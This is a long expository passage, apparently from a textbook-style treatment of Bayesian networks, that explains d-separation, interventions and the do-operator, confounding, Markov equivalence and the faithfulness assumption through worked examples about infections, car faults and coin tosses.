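The direction of the change also depends on how the values are labelled. In the textbook's student network, a student with a C in the course has a 7.9% chance of being highly intelligent. Learning that the course was hard raises this to 11%. The textbook still calls this explaining away, because the hard course makes low intelligence, the competing explanation for the poor grade, less likely.

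An unobserved third cause can also reverse the direction. Druzdzel and Henrion give an example in which an effect C has three independent causes, A, B and X, and A and B compete whether X is present or absent. The table below shows the probabilities of C, and its last column averages over X when X has probability 0.5.

| Causes present | X present | X absent | X unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
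| Only one of A and B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Neither A nor B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |

When X is present, 0.99 × 0.6 is less than 0.8 × 0.8, so B explains away A. B also explains away A when X is absent. But when X is unknown, 0.99 × 0.3 = 0.297 is more than 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so B makes A more likely. This happens because B also explains away X, and C is stronger evidence for A when X is absent. This reversal can't happen with noisy-OR tables. With other tables, two causes that compete when everything else is fixed may not compete when something else is unknown.

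### d-separation

In a larger network, two variables may be connected by several paths, each containing a mixture of the three shapes. The rule for such cases is d-separation, where "d" stands for "directional". Geiger, Verma and Pearl (2013), in *d-Separation*, define it in terms of paths, which may follow arrows in either direction. A variable is a collider on a path if the arrows on both sides of it point into it. A set Z of known variables blocks a path if at least one of these conditions is met:

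1. The path passes through a variable that is in Z and is not a collider on that path.
2. The path passes through a collider that is not in Z and has no descendant in Z.

Z d-separates A from B if it blocks every path between them. Z d-separates two sets of variables if it d-separates every variable in one from every variable in the other.

A variable can be a collider on one path but not on another. For example, the failure to start is a collider on the path between the battery and the tank, but it is the middle of a chain from the battery to the driver's lateness.

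If Z d-separates A from B, they are independent given Z in every distribution that factorises according to the graph. If Z does not d-separate them, they are dependent given Z in at least one such distribution. Geiger and Pearl (2013) prove this second claim in *On the Logic of Causal Models*, so no other rule based on the graph alone could find more independences. Meek's stronger result is that, without d-separation, A and B are dependent given Z in almost all such distributions.

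### Both shapes in one network

Geiger and Pearl illustrate d-separation with five numbered variables. The car network takes the same form if the faults have a common cause, a careless owner who neglects the battery and forgets to buy fuel:

- Careless owner → Flat battery
- Careless owner → Empty tank
- Flat battery → No start
- Empty tank → No start
- No start → Late

Two paths now connect the faults. One runs through their common cause, the careless owner, and the other through their common effect, the failure to start.

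| What is known | Path through the owner | Path through the failure to start | The two faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Open | Blocked | Dependent |
| Whether the owner is careless | Blocked | Blocked | Independent |
| Whether the owner is careless and whether the driver is late | Blocked | Open | Dependent |
| Whether the car started | Open | Open | Dependent |

Learning about the owner removes the dependence, and then learning about the lateness creates a new one. An analyst who adjusts for every available variable may therefore introduce a dependence.

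If we know the car did not start, both paths are open and may work in opposite directions. Carelessness tends to make the faults occur together, while explaining away makes each fault less likely when the other is present. For some values in the tables, the two effects would cancel exactly, and the faults would be independent even though they are not d-separated.

The same rule applies to other pairs of variables. Two paths lead from the careless owner to the lateness, one through each fault, and the failure to start is the middle of a chain on both. Knowing whether the car started therefore blocks both paths, and the owner's carelessness then gives no further information about the lateness. Knowing only the state of the battery would block one path and leave the path through the tank open.

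Information can also pass through several colliders in a row. In an example from Henrion and Druzdzel, Harry starts sneezing at a new acquaintance's house, either because he has a cold or because he is allergic to a cat. He notices paw prints and then hears a dog bark. The path from the bark to the cold is

Barking ← Dog → Paw prints ← Cat → Allergy → Sneezing ← Cold

The path is open because both colliders, the paw prints and the sneezing, are known and no other variable between its ends is. The dog explains the paw prints, so a cat is less likely, and so is an allergy, which makes a cold more likely. With the example's probabilities, the chance of a cold is 0.52 after the sneeze, falls to about 0.27 after the paw prints and rises to about 0.45 after the bark. If Harry had not seen the paw prints, the bark would not have changed the probability of a cold.

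Checking every path by hand soon becomes impractical, because the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Geiger and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of arrows. They also describe an equivalent method, due to Steffen Lauritzen and colleagues, that is easier to use on paper:

1. Keep only the two variables of interest, the known variables and all their ancestors.
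2. Draw a link between any two parents that share a child.
3. Remove the arrowheads.
4. Check whether every route between the two variables passes through a known variable. If so, they are d-separated.

Suppose we know only that the owner is careless. The first step removes the failure to start and the lateness, leaving only the route between the battery and the tank that passes through the owner's carelessness. If we also know about the lateness, the failure to start stays in the graph because it is an ancestor of the lateness. The second step then links the battery directly to the tank, so they are not d-separated. DAGitty's *d-Separation Without Tears*, an interactive tutorial adapted from Pearl's book *Causality*, lets readers practise by clicking on a variable to see how knowing it changes the connections.

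### The three shapes compared

The table below assumes that the outer variables have no other connection and that no special probability values create extra independences. The last column covers a measurement that depends only on the middle variable, such as the imperfect infection test described earlier. The common effect's different pattern sometimes allows an algorithm to recognise it in data.

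| Shape | Example | Middle unknown | Middle known | Only a noisy measurement of the middle known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause, A ← C → B | Cough ← Infection → Fever | Dependent | Independent | Dependent |
| Chain, A → C → B | Contact → Infection → Fever | Dependent | Independent | Dependent |
| Common effect, X → E ← Y | Flat battery → No start ← Empty tank | Independent | Dependent | Dependent |

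## Why a common cause implies no causal effect between its children

A doctor can use the rules so far to work out what to expect after observing a symptom. To bring down fevers, the doctor also has to know what would happen after a change, such as giving every patient a cough medicine. In the infection example, fever is more than twice as common among patients with a cough as among the rest, but if the arrows are causal, stopping the coughs would not prevent any fevers.

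### Intervention and the truncated factorisation

An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, which cuts it off from its usual causes. Judea Pearl's notation do(A = a) means setting A to the value a. P(B | A = a) is the probability of B among the cases where A happened to take that value, while P(B | do(A = a)) is the probability of B if someone gave A that value in every case. Shalizi describes conditioning as selecting a sub-population and intervening as producing a new one.

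The causal effect of A on B is the change in the distribution of B when an intervention sets A to different values. If the distribution of B is the same for every value of A set this way, A has no causal effect on B.

Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, gives the rule for calculating the result of an intervention in a causal network. Take the ordinary factorisation, drop the factor for the variable under intervention and keep all the others:

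P(all other variables | do(A = a)) = the product of P(X | parents of X) over every variable X except A, with A = a wherever A appears as a parent

This is the truncated factorisation. On the graph, it amounts to deleting the arrows into A and keeping the arrows out of it.

Heckerman counts an action as setting a variable only if it has no side effects beyond those that follow from the variable itself. For example, draining the fluid from a car's battery sets the battery to "bad". Blowing up the car also makes the battery bad, but it doesn't count as setting the battery because the explosion empties the fuel tank too.

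### Observing a cough and causing one

The infection network factorises as P(C) P(A | C) P(B | C), where C is infection, A is cough and B is fever. Setting A removes the middle factor:

P(C, B | do(A)) = P(C) P(B | C)

Summing over infected and uninfected patients gives a fever probability of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The calculation doesn't use the value chosen for A, so the probability is the same whether the intervention causes a cough or suppresses one.

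| | Fever with a cough | Fever without a cough | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor observes whether the patient coughs | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| An intervention decides whether the patient coughs | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The association between cough and fever is 0.36, but the effect of cough on fever is zero. A cough that arises in the usual way is evidence of infection, which makes fever more likely. A cough caused by pepper gives no evidence of infection, so the probabilities of infection and fever both stay at 0.5.

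Real medicines control a symptom less completely than the do-operator does. Suppose a cough medicine stops half of all coughs, whether or not the patient is infected. This changes the probability table for A, but A still depends on C. The probability of fever is still 0.5 over all patients and 0.68 among those who cough. Among patients without a cough, it rises from 0.32 to 0.44, because that group now includes infected people whose coughs the medicine stopped. A doctor who looked only at patients without a cough might wrongly conclude that the medicine causes fevers.

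A randomised trial intervenes by tossing a coin. If the coin alone decides who coughs, infection is equally common in both groups, and the difference in fever between them estimates the causal effect of coughing on fever. Sometimes randomisation has already happened for another purpose. Ambuehl and colleagues give the example of the US draft lottery, which Joshua Angrist used to study the effect of military service. The lottery separated service from causes such as social background that usually determine who enlists.

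With the same numbers, the whole association of 0.36 is instead a causal effect in the chain from contact (A) to infection (C) to fever (B). Contact has no parents, so setting it removes only P(A) and leaves P(C | A) P(B | C).

Observing one effect of a common cause can make the value of another effect certain, even when neither affects the other. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which a player rolls two dice and reports their sum and their difference. The difference is zero with probability 1/6. If the sum is 2, both dice show a one, so the difference must be zero. But if the player announces a sum of 2 whatever the dice show, the probability that the difference is zero is still 1/6.

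### The argument, premise by premise

The reasoning behind the zero does not depend on the numbers in the tables:

1. The graph is causal, so each variable's parents are its direct causes.
2. No directed path, meaning a path that follows the arrows, runs from A to B.
3. Intervening on A removes the arrows into A and leaves every other table as it was.
4. Therefore, intervening on A does not change the distribution of B.

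The distribution of B depends only on the tables for B and its ancestors, because the tables for all other variables sum to one and drop out of the calculation. If no directed path runs from A to B, A is not an ancestor of B, so replacing A's table does not change the distribution of B. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) states the general result that an intervention affects only the descendants of its target.

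A has no effect on B because no directed path runs from A to B, whether or not they share a common cause. The common cause C explains why A and B are associated. The claim that "a common cause implies no effect between its children" is therefore shorthand that holds when the whole graph is A ← C → B, where the common cause is the only connection between the children.

The argument requires the arrows to represent causation, not only a factorisation. If the naive Bayes classifier for heart disease has obesity and chest pain as its features, its graph has the common-cause shape, and reading it causally implies that losing weight has no effect on chest pain. But obesity contributes to heart disease, which causes chest pain, so losing weight may well help.

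Reading the arrows out of the common cause as causal effects depends on the same premise. In the infection network, curing the infection lowers the probability of fever from 0.8 to 0.2 only if the arrow from infection to fever is causal. In the classifier, curing heart disease would not cause weight loss. A reader who correctly avoids inferring an effect between two children may still be wrong to infer that the parent affects either of them.

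A and B can share a cause while A also affects B, so it matters whether the diagram has a directed path from A to B. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one. As Pearl points out, an arrow indicates only that a direct influence is possible, while leaving it out asserts that there is none. An indirect path also counts. If coughing kept patients awake and lack of sleep caused fevers, coughing would affect fever without a direct arrow between them.

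Feedback can create such a route over time. Suppose suppressing a cough made the infection last longer. Cough and infection would then affect each other, which an acyclic graph can't show with one variable for each. Ambuehl and colleagues describe the standard solution, which is to use separate variables for each day. Today's cough would then affect tomorrow's infection and, through it, tomorrow's fever.

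If the rest of the graph is right, we can use data to test the premise that no arrow runs from cough to fever. Such an arrow would normally make cough and fever dependent among infected patients. In the clinic's records, the probability of fever in that group is 0.8 with or without a cough, which is evidence that the arrow is absent. But the test works only together with the other assumptions, because the chain from contact to fever also passes it, even though contact does affect fever.

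An intervention meant to change one child of a common cause may also change the other directly. A cold remedy, for example, might combine a cough suppressant with paracetamol, which reduces fever. Suppose it lowers the probability of fever in infected patients from 0.8 to 0.4. The overall probability of fever then falls from 0.5 to 0.3, although the cough still has no effect on the fever. The graph correctly implies that suppressing the cough alone would not change the probability of fever, but the remedy intervenes on both variables.

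Modularity is the assumption that one mechanism can change while the others stay the same. It can fail even when the causal arrows are correct, for instance if the only available way to change A also changes how B responds to C.

### When one child also affects the other

Suppose coughing does raise the probability of fever, so the network gains an arrow A → B. The table for fever now needs four rows.

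| | Fever with a cough | Fever without a cough |
|---|---|---|
| Infected | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Uninfected | 0.40 | 0.15 |

Coughing raises the probability of fever by 0.25 among both infected and uninfected patients. As before, half the patients are infected, and cough and fever each have probability 0.8 with an infection and 0.2 without one.

Of the patients who cough, 80% are infected, so their probability of fever is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.76. Of the patients who don't cough, 20% are infected, so their probability of fever is 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.24. The association between cough and fever is 0.76 − 0.24 = 0.52, more than twice the causal effect of 0.25.

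The truncated factorisation gives the correct effect. Dropping the factor for cough leaves P(C) P(B | A, C), and adding up over the values of C gives the adjustment formula:

P(B | do(A)) = P(C) P(B | A, C) + P(¬C) P(B | A, ¬C)

With a cough, P(B | do(A)) is 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.625. Without one, it is 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.375. The difference is 0.25. The other 0.27 of the association is due to confounding, which occurs when P(B | A) differs from P(B | do(A)).

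The two calculations use the same four probabilities of fever and differ only in how they weight infected and uninfected patients. Observing a cough changes the share of infected patients to 80%, while causing one leaves it at 50%. In the original network, which has no arrow from cough to fever, the adjustment formula gives a fever probability of 0.5 whether a cough is caused or prevented, so the effect is zero. The formula therefore works whether or not cough affects fever, as long as infection is their only common cause and the clinic has measured it accurately.

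Confounding can even reverse the apparent direction of an effect. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Most resistant patients have high blood pressure, and nobody else does. Doctors usually prescribe a drug to patients with high blood pressure and withhold it from the rest. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the others. In this example, 74% of patients who take the drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But only 25% would survive if everyone took it, compared with 40% if nobody did.

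Resistance is the common cause here, but the analyst doesn't have to measure it. The doctors' decisions depend on resistance only through blood pressure, so adjusting for blood pressure is enough:

| | Share of patients | Survival with the drug | Survival without the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 23.75% | 100% | 70% |
| Normal blood pressure | 76.25% | 1.6% | 30.7% |
| Weighted average | | 25% | 40% |

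Choosing what to adjust for requires causal knowledge. A traditional definition treats a variable as a possible confounder if it is associated with both the treatment and the outcome. Pearl objects that a variable on the causal path between them also meets this definition. Infection is on that path in the contact example, and adjusting for it would suggest that contact has no effect on fever, although preventing contact lowers the probability of fever from 0.68 to 0.32. Adjusting for infection gives the right answer in the cough example, even though the two examples have identical tables of data.

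Many practical questions involve both kinds of path. In Shalizi's example, brushing one's teeth might prevent heart disease by preventing gum disease, which causes inflammation. But health-conscious people tend to brush regularly, exercise and eat well. An analyst would want to adjust for health consciousness, which influences both brushing and the other habits, but not for gum disease or inflammation, because brushing might prevent heart disease through them.

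### The common effect

In the network Flat battery → No start ← Empty tank, a causal reading implies that each fault affects whether the car starts. The battery has no parents, so setting its state gives the same probability of No start as observing it. The probability that the car does not start is 0.2 × 0.964 + 0.8 × 0.82 = 0.85 with a flat battery and 0.2 × 0.82 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24 with a good one. The effect of a flat battery is therefore to raise this probability by about 0.60.

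An empty tank and a flat battery don't affect each other, because no directed path connects them. The only path between them has both arrows pointing into the failure to start. Emptying the tank removes P(Y) from the factorisation but leaves the battery's probability table unchanged, so the probability of a flat battery remains 0.2.

Neither fault affects the other, even after the car has failed to start, when the two are strongly associated. Finding a full tank in a car that won't start raises the probability of a flat battery from 47% to 67%, but if a mechanic fills the tanks of all the cars that won't start, the share with flat batteries remains 47%.

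Intervening on a common effect removes the association between its causes, because explaining away occurs only when the effect came about through its usual causes. Suppose an immobiliser stops every car from starting. The failure to start then has a cause unrelated to the battery or the tank, and the truncated factorisation leaves P(X) P(Y). The probability of a flat battery is 0.2, whether the tank is full or empty.

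Adjustment removes a spurious association due to a common cause, but it creates one if the analyst adjusts for a common effect. In a model from Shalizi, smoking stains the teeth and leaves tar in the lungs, and tar and asbestos both cause cancer. Asbestos exposure and yellow teeth are independent in the population. But a regression of tooth colour on asbestos that controls for cancer would show an association, which would be statistically significant with enough data. The usual interpretation would be that asbestos changes the colour of teeth "other variables being held equal", even though the model contains no causal path from asbestos to tooth colour.

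### What a causal reading adds

A probabilistic reading of the infection network describes only the distribution that the clinic's records come from, while a causal reading describes many distributions. *Markov categories, causal theories, and the do-calculus* (2022) defines a causal Bayesian network as representing a collection of distributions, including one for each possible intervention. Each of the three yes-or-no variables can be left alone, set to "yes" or set to "no", so under the causal reading the network's five numbers determine 27 distributions.

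That takes two assumptions. One is the causal Markov condition, familiar from the discussion of Reichenbach's principle, and it guarantees that the joint distribution factorises along the causal graph. Pearl derives the condition from a model in which each variable is a function of its parents and background factors outside the graph. It follows if the graph has no cycles and the background factors for different variables are independent.

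The causal Markov condition can fail when the background factors are not independent, as in an electrical circuit described by Heckerman. Two buffers in a row each pass on the voltage they receive, so the causal graph is Input → Middle → Output. Overheating can make both buffers fail. If the input is high and the middle voltage is low, the first buffer has failed. The circuit has probably overheated, so the second buffer is more likely to have failed too. The input therefore gives information about the output even when the middle voltage is known, which violates the condition. Adding temperature to the graph as a cause of both the middle and output voltages restores it.

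The other assumption is stability under intervention, which is modularity applied to the whole network. When someone sets one variable, the tables for the others must stay the same. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes that researchers can test the independences behind a factorisation with any ordering of the variables, but passing doesn't mean the factorisation will still hold when someone controls a variable.

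In the student example, the networks Intelligence → SAT and SAT → Intelligence fit the same records equally well. Suppose someone leaks the answers and every student gets a high score. Under a causal reading, the first network implies that 30% of students are still highly intelligent, while the second implies that 87.3% now are. The first assumes that the leak doesn't change the overall distribution of intelligence, and the second assumes that it doesn't change the distribution of intelligence among students with a given score. We can't tell from the records which assumption is right, because they were collected when there was no leak.

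Heckerman calls a network that represents only independences "acausal". He warns against applying methods for learning acausal networks to causal ones without further thought, and experiments show why. Every complete record helps to estimate every table in an acausal network, but in a causal network, a record from an experiment that set a variable must not be used to estimate that variable's own table. If researchers make 100 patients cough, the number of coughs reflects the experiment's design, not how often infection causes coughing. The same records can still help to estimate how often infected patients have fevers.

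Heckerman shows that the methods for acausal networks carry over to causal networks under extra assumptions. One of these, that what would happen to a person under one setting is independent of what would happen to them under another, is often false. For example, someone who quits smoking and still gets lung cancer would probably also have got it if they had kept smoking. A network that ignores this dependence gives wrong answers about what would have happened to that person, but it can still correctly estimate how common cancer would be if people quit and if they continued.

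### Does probability theory suffice?

Researchers disagree about whether causal inference needs anything beyond probability theory. Pearl argues that it does, because one cannot determine from the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases whether curing the symptoms would cure the disease. He says probability theory can express only that symptoms and diseases are dependent, not that symptoms do not cause diseases. On his view, the do-operator makes it possible to express such causal claims. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *“The Book of Why” by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019), doubts that the operator makes sense as a general construct.

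In December 2025, Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025), in *Position*, argued that probabilistic modelling is sufficient. Their recipe is to write down one joint distribution that covers both the world as observed and the world after the intervention. For the infection example, let C, A and B describe patients in the clinic's records, and let C\*, A\* and B\* describe patients whose coughs are under the experimenter's control. The modeller then states how the two sets of variables are related:

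- Infection is equally common in both worlds, so P(C\*) = P(C).
- The experimenter chooses A\* without regard to C\*.
- Infection leads to fever in the same way in both worlds, so P(B\* | C\*) = P(B | C).

Ordinary probability then gives P(B\* | A\*) = 0.5, without the do-operator.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues use aspirin as an example. People with severe headaches take more of it, and their headaches also last longer, so a higher dose goes with a longer headache in the simulated data. A joint model of this observed world and a second world, in which the dose is assigned, correctly implies that doubling the assigned dose would halve the expected duration. On this account, the do-operator is a convenient shorthand for specifying the second world. Mlodozeniec and colleagues want to keep it, but they argue that spelling out both worlds makes the assumptions easier to see and works better for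 problems that don't fit on a graph, such as a card game in which a die roll determines the number of cards and therefore the number of variables.

*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) shows that, without further assumptions, the distribution of the observed variables never determines the results of all interventions. Bareinboim and colleagues prove a related theorem that observational information almost always leaves some questions about interventions unanswered, and that information about interventions almost always leaves some questions about what would have happened otherwise unanswered. They connect the theorem to Nancy Cartwright's slogan "no causes-in, no causes-out".

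These results don't refute the recipe, because it adds assumptions to the observed distribution. But they do show how much the result depends on those assumptions. In the infection example, replacing P(C\*) = P(C) with P(C\* | A\*) = P(C | A) changes the probability of fever after a cough from 0.5 to 0.68. That would be the right assumption if A stood for contact. Both assumptions are ordinary statements of probability, and the clinic's records are equally compatible with either, so choosing between them requires knowing what causes what.

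Mlodozeniec and colleagues accept this and give examples of how the choice can go wrong. Aspirin works through chemicals called prostaglandins, so a modeller who made their level independent of the dose would remove the drug's main effect from the model. A modeller who overlooked fever might also get the wrong answer, if fever influences how much aspirin people take and indicates a type of headache that responds differently to it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also quote Gelman as agreeing with Pearl that data analysis alone cannot solve causal problems. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, say that causal inference requires assumptions beyond those of purely associational analysis.

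Much of the dispute is therefore about words, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues believe. Statistics is enough if "statistical" includes any model that someone can write in the language of probability, but not if it refers only to the distribution of the observed variables. They approvingly quote researcher Taco Cohen's joke that a causal Bayesian network is a Bayesian network "with the word 'causal' prepended". Anyone who adds the word leaves the mathematics unchanged but makes a claim about what would happen after an intervention.

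Neither position supports reading causal effects directly from a network learned from observational data. Such a network has only one set of variables, which describe the observed world. The equations linking this world to the world after an intervention have to come from an experiment or from knowledge of the subject.

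## Which arrows the data can fix and which they cannot

Under some general assumptions, observational data can fix the direction of some causal arrows but not others. Which arrows the data can fix depends largely on v-structures.

### When two graphs are equivalent

Two graphs are Markov equivalent when they imply the same conditional independences. Verma and Pearl (1990) prove in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* that this happens exactly when the graphs have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same v-structures.

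The links must match because they affect which variables can be independent. No set of known variables d-separates two variables joined by an arrow, but any two variables without an arrow between them are d-separated once all their parents are known.

The v-structures must match for a similar reason. Suppose A and B each have a link to C but not to each other. If C is their common cause or the middle of a chain, the path through C stays open until C is known, so any set that d-separates A from B must include C. If C is their common effect, knowing C opens the path, so any set that d-separates them must exclude C. The rest of the proof shows that if two graphs have the same links and v-structures, every open path in one has a counterpart in the other.

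With three variables, the 25 possible graphs fall into 11 equivalence classes.

| Number of links | Graphs | Equivalence classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One | 6 | 3 |
| Two | 12 | 6 |
| Three | 6 | 1 |

The two links A – C and C – B allow four graphs: two chains, a common cause and a common effect. The chains and the common cause form one class because all three imply that A and B are independent given C. The common effect is alone in its class because it implies that A and B are independent when C is unknown.

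With three links, none of the six possible graphs implies any independence, so all six are equivalent. In each graph, one variable has two incoming arrows, but its parents are linked, so this is not a v-structure.

### Three graphs for one table

The common-cause graph and both chains fit the infection table equally well and give the same table entries. But the three graphs imply different effects if we read their arrows causally. The table below shows how much the probability of one variable changes when an intervention switches another from "no" to "yes".

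| Graph | Cough on fever | Fever on cough | Infection on cough | Infection on fever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cough ← Infection → Fever | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cough → Infection → Fever | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Fever → Infection → Cough | 0 | 0.36 | 0.6 | 0 |

The effect of cough on fever is therefore 0, 0.36 or 0, depending on the graph, and we cannot tell from the clinic's records which is right. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that a modeller can use any graph in an equivalence class to state independences, but the choice matters for calculating the result of an intervention.

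A learning program that scores the graphs still cannot choose among the three. For 1,000 patients whose records match the table exactly, all three have a log-likelihood of −1,694.0, five free parameters and a BIC of −1,711.2. BIC is called score equivalent because it always gives such graphs the same score. The program can rule out the common effect Cough → Infection ← Fever, which scores −1,781.0 because it wrongly implies that cough and fever are independent.

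### Arrows that depend on the order of the columns

As in the Asia example, a hill-climbing program may break such ties by pointing the arrow from the earlier column to the later one. Suppose the columns are in alphabetical order: cough, fever, infection. Linking infection to either symptom, in either direction, improves the score equally, so the program starts with Cough → Infection. It then adds Infection → Fever, because the opposite arrow would create a v-structure that fits the data worse. A reader who read these arrows as causal would conclude that preventing coughs prevents fevers.

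If someone renames the infection column "bacterial infection", it moves to the front, though the patients' data don't change. The same program then draws both arrows out of infection, and the causal reading implies that preventing coughs has no effect on fevers.

Kitson and Constantinou (2022), in *The Impact of Variable Ordering on Bayesian Network Structure Learning*, measured how much column order affects the learned network, using artificial data from 16 known networks. The direction of the first arrow is always arbitrary. In Hailfinder, a network for forecasting severe weather, the directions of the first eight arrows were arbitrary. Kitson and Constantinou scored accuracy from 0 to 1 using F1, which penalises both missing and false links.

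| Change | Average change in F1 for hill climbing |
|---|---|
| From the worst column order to the best | +0.41 |
| From alphabetical order to the best | +0.22 |
| One hundred times more data | +0.16 |

These are real errors, because the comparison ignored differences between equivalent graphs. One wrong tie-break can lead to other mistakes, as it did in the Asia network.

In 2025, Kitson and Constantinou proposed a remedy, Tabu-Stable, which uses the data to order the variables. It returns the same graph however the columns are arranged, unless two columns are identical. It raised the average F1 of a standard program from 0.44 to 0.50 on 17 networks of categorical variables, but F1 fell from 0.56 to 0.53 on seven networks of continuous variables. Stability makes the results reproducible, but when the program breaks a tie, the data still provide no evidence for the direction it picks.

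### How a v-structure shows up in data

A learning program does better with the car that won't start. Of the four graphs that link the failure to start with each fault, only Flat battery → No start ← Empty tank has the right pattern of independences. In records of 1,000 cars that match the earlier table exactly, its BIC is 34 points higher than that of the other three, even though it needs an extra parameter.

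Verma and Pearl's procedure for recovering a graph from independences relies on this difference:

1. For each pair of variables, look for a set of other variables that makes them independent. If there is none, link the pair.
2. For each unlinked pair with a shared neighbour, check whether they are still independent when the neighbour is known as well. If not, point both links at the neighbour.
3. Direct any other link that has only one possible direction, because the opposite one would create a new v-structure or a cycle.

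The result is a partially directed graph. *A Local Method for Identifying Causal Relations under Markov Equivalence* (2021) defines it as having an arrow only if every member of the equivalence class has that arrow. Every other link is a plain line, which normally means that its direction is unknown. The graph is also called a completed pattern, essential graph or CPDAG. Solus (2026) warns in *Algebraic Implicitization Techniques in the Graphical Models Program* that some authors and programs use a two-headed arrow instead of a plain line, although in causal work that symbol usually stands for a hidden common cause.

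### Orienting a network step by step

The network with the careless owner contains both a common cause and a common effect. Suppose a program has found the network's five links and the independences that hold, but not yet the direction of any link.

The program starts with the two faults, a flat battery and an empty tank, which are independent given the owner's carelessness. They share two neighbours in the graph, the owner's carelessness and the failure to start. The faults become dependent when the failure to start is also known, so the program draws the v-structure Flat battery → No start ← Empty tank. It draws no v-structure at the owner's carelessness, because the faults are independent given that variable.

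The battery and the driver's lateness are independent given the failure to start, so they can't form a v-structure there. The battery's arrow already points into the failure to start, so the link to lateness must be No start → Late, although that arrow is not part of any v-structure.

The owner and the failure to start are independent given both faults, which creates no further arrows. The finished graph is:

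- Careless owner — Flat battery
- Careless owner — Empty tank
- Flat battery → No start
- Empty tank → No start
- No start → Late

The two plain lines can't both point at the owner's carelessness, because that would create a new v-structure, so three graphs remain. In the first, carelessness causes both faults. In the second, a flat battery causes carelessness, which causes an empty tank. In the third, an empty tank causes carelessness, which causes a flat battery. Most people would immediately reject the second and third, but they would be using what they know about owners and cars, not the data. The data fix all the arrows around the common effect but neither of the arrows out of the common cause.

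Even when the data fix an arrow's direction, they may not fix the size of the effect. Suppose half of owners are careless, and a flat battery and an empty tank each have probability 0.3 with a careless owner and 0.1 otherwise. If carelessness causes both faults, a flat battery raises the probability that the car won't start by 0.605. If a flat battery causes carelessness, the increase is 0.621, because the flat battery also makes an empty tank more likely.

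### When a fixed arrow is a cause

So far, the arrows describe only independences. A forum post, *Why do minimal bayes nets often correspond to causal models*, asks what such arrows have to do with causality at all. The usual answer is that they are causal under four assumptions:

1. **The causal Markov condition.** This is the assumption introduced with Reichenbach's principle.
2. **Faithfulness.** The distribution contains no independences except those that the causal graph implies by d-separation.
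3. **No hidden common cause.** The data include every common cause of two or more measured variables.
4. **No selection.** Whether a case enters the data does not depend on the variables in the graph.

If the causal graph has no cycles, the causal Markov condition ensures that every independence the graph implies holds in the distribution, and faithfulness ensures that no others do. The true causal graph therefore belongs to the equivalence class that a perfect learner would find. An arrow shared by every member of the class must be in the true graph, so it is causal.

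Hidden common causes and selection can both produce misleading arrows. Faithfulness can fail even when the records are complete and nobody has selected them.

### Two coins and a bell

Someone tosses two fair coins, and a bell rings if they match. The causal graph is First coin → Bell ← Second coin. The bell rings with probability 0.5. If the first coin lands heads, the bell rings when the second also lands heads, so the probability is still 0.5, and the same is true for tails. The bell is therefore independent of the first coin and, by the same reasoning, of the second.

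Each coin is independent of the bell, but the graph does not imply this because it has an arrow from each coin to the bell, so faithfulness fails. A program that begins by testing pairs of variables would find all three pairs independent, remove every link and report that no variable affects another, even though the two coins together determine whether the bell rings.

Even if we knew that there was a v-structure, the data couldn't show which variable is the common effect. Any two of the three variables determine the third, and every pair is independent. The same table therefore also fits graphs in which the first or second coin is the common effect, although the three graphs are not Markov equivalent.

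*A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) discusses a version in which the effect is sometimes wrong at random, and these errors don't restore the missing dependences. It proposes a weaker assumption that allows for such cases, so that programs can look for dependences among three variables at once. Lee, Krishnamoorthy and Piatkowski (2026) show in *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* that three variables aren't always enough. If a bell usually rings when the number of heads among three fair coins is odd, even two of the coins together give no information about whether it rings.

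The usual defence of faithfulness is that such cases need exact probabilities. *The lesson of causal discovery algorithms for quantum correlations* (2012) defines faithfulness as the absence of fine-tuning, meaning that the independences survive changes in the probabilities. The coins fail this test because, if each lands heads with probability 0.6, the bell rings with probability 0.6 after a head on the first coin and 0.4 after a tail. The paper also repeats Pearl's analogy of someone who sees a chair and infers that there is one chair, not two with one exactly hiding the other.

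Mathematical results support this defence. Besides Meek's finding that unfaithful tables have probability zero, *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (2024) proves that the faithful networks on a given graph form an open and dense set, so a small enough change to a faithful network leaves it faithful, and an arbitrarily small change can make an unfaithful one faithful. Lee and colleagues caution that such results depend on somewhat arbitrary choices about what counts as typical.

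Near violations of faithfulness would be a problem even if exact violations never occurred. If both coins land heads with probability 0.51, the network is faithful, but the first coin changes the probability of the bell by only 0.02. A standard test at the 5% level would need about 20,000 tosses to detect this difference four times out of five. With a few hundred tosses, a program would usually make the same mistake as with fair coins.

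Small samples can also hide stronger dependences. Lee and colleagues simulated an effect that usually occurs when exactly one of three causes is present. The network is faithful, but with 100 cases a standard algorithm found only 28% of the relevant variables. Their own algorithm, which can evaluate four variables at a time, found all of them. With 1,000 cases, both algorithms found every relevant variable.

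### How many graphs remain

The share of arrows that data can fix varies greatly between networks. In half of the 16 networks that Kitson and Constantinou used in 2022, fewer than a fifth of the arrows are reversible, meaning that they become plain lines in the partially directed graph. A network about mildew in wheat has no reversible arrows, while all 17 arrows in a protein-signalling network are reversible, so the independences in even unlimited observational data would not fix the direction of any of them.

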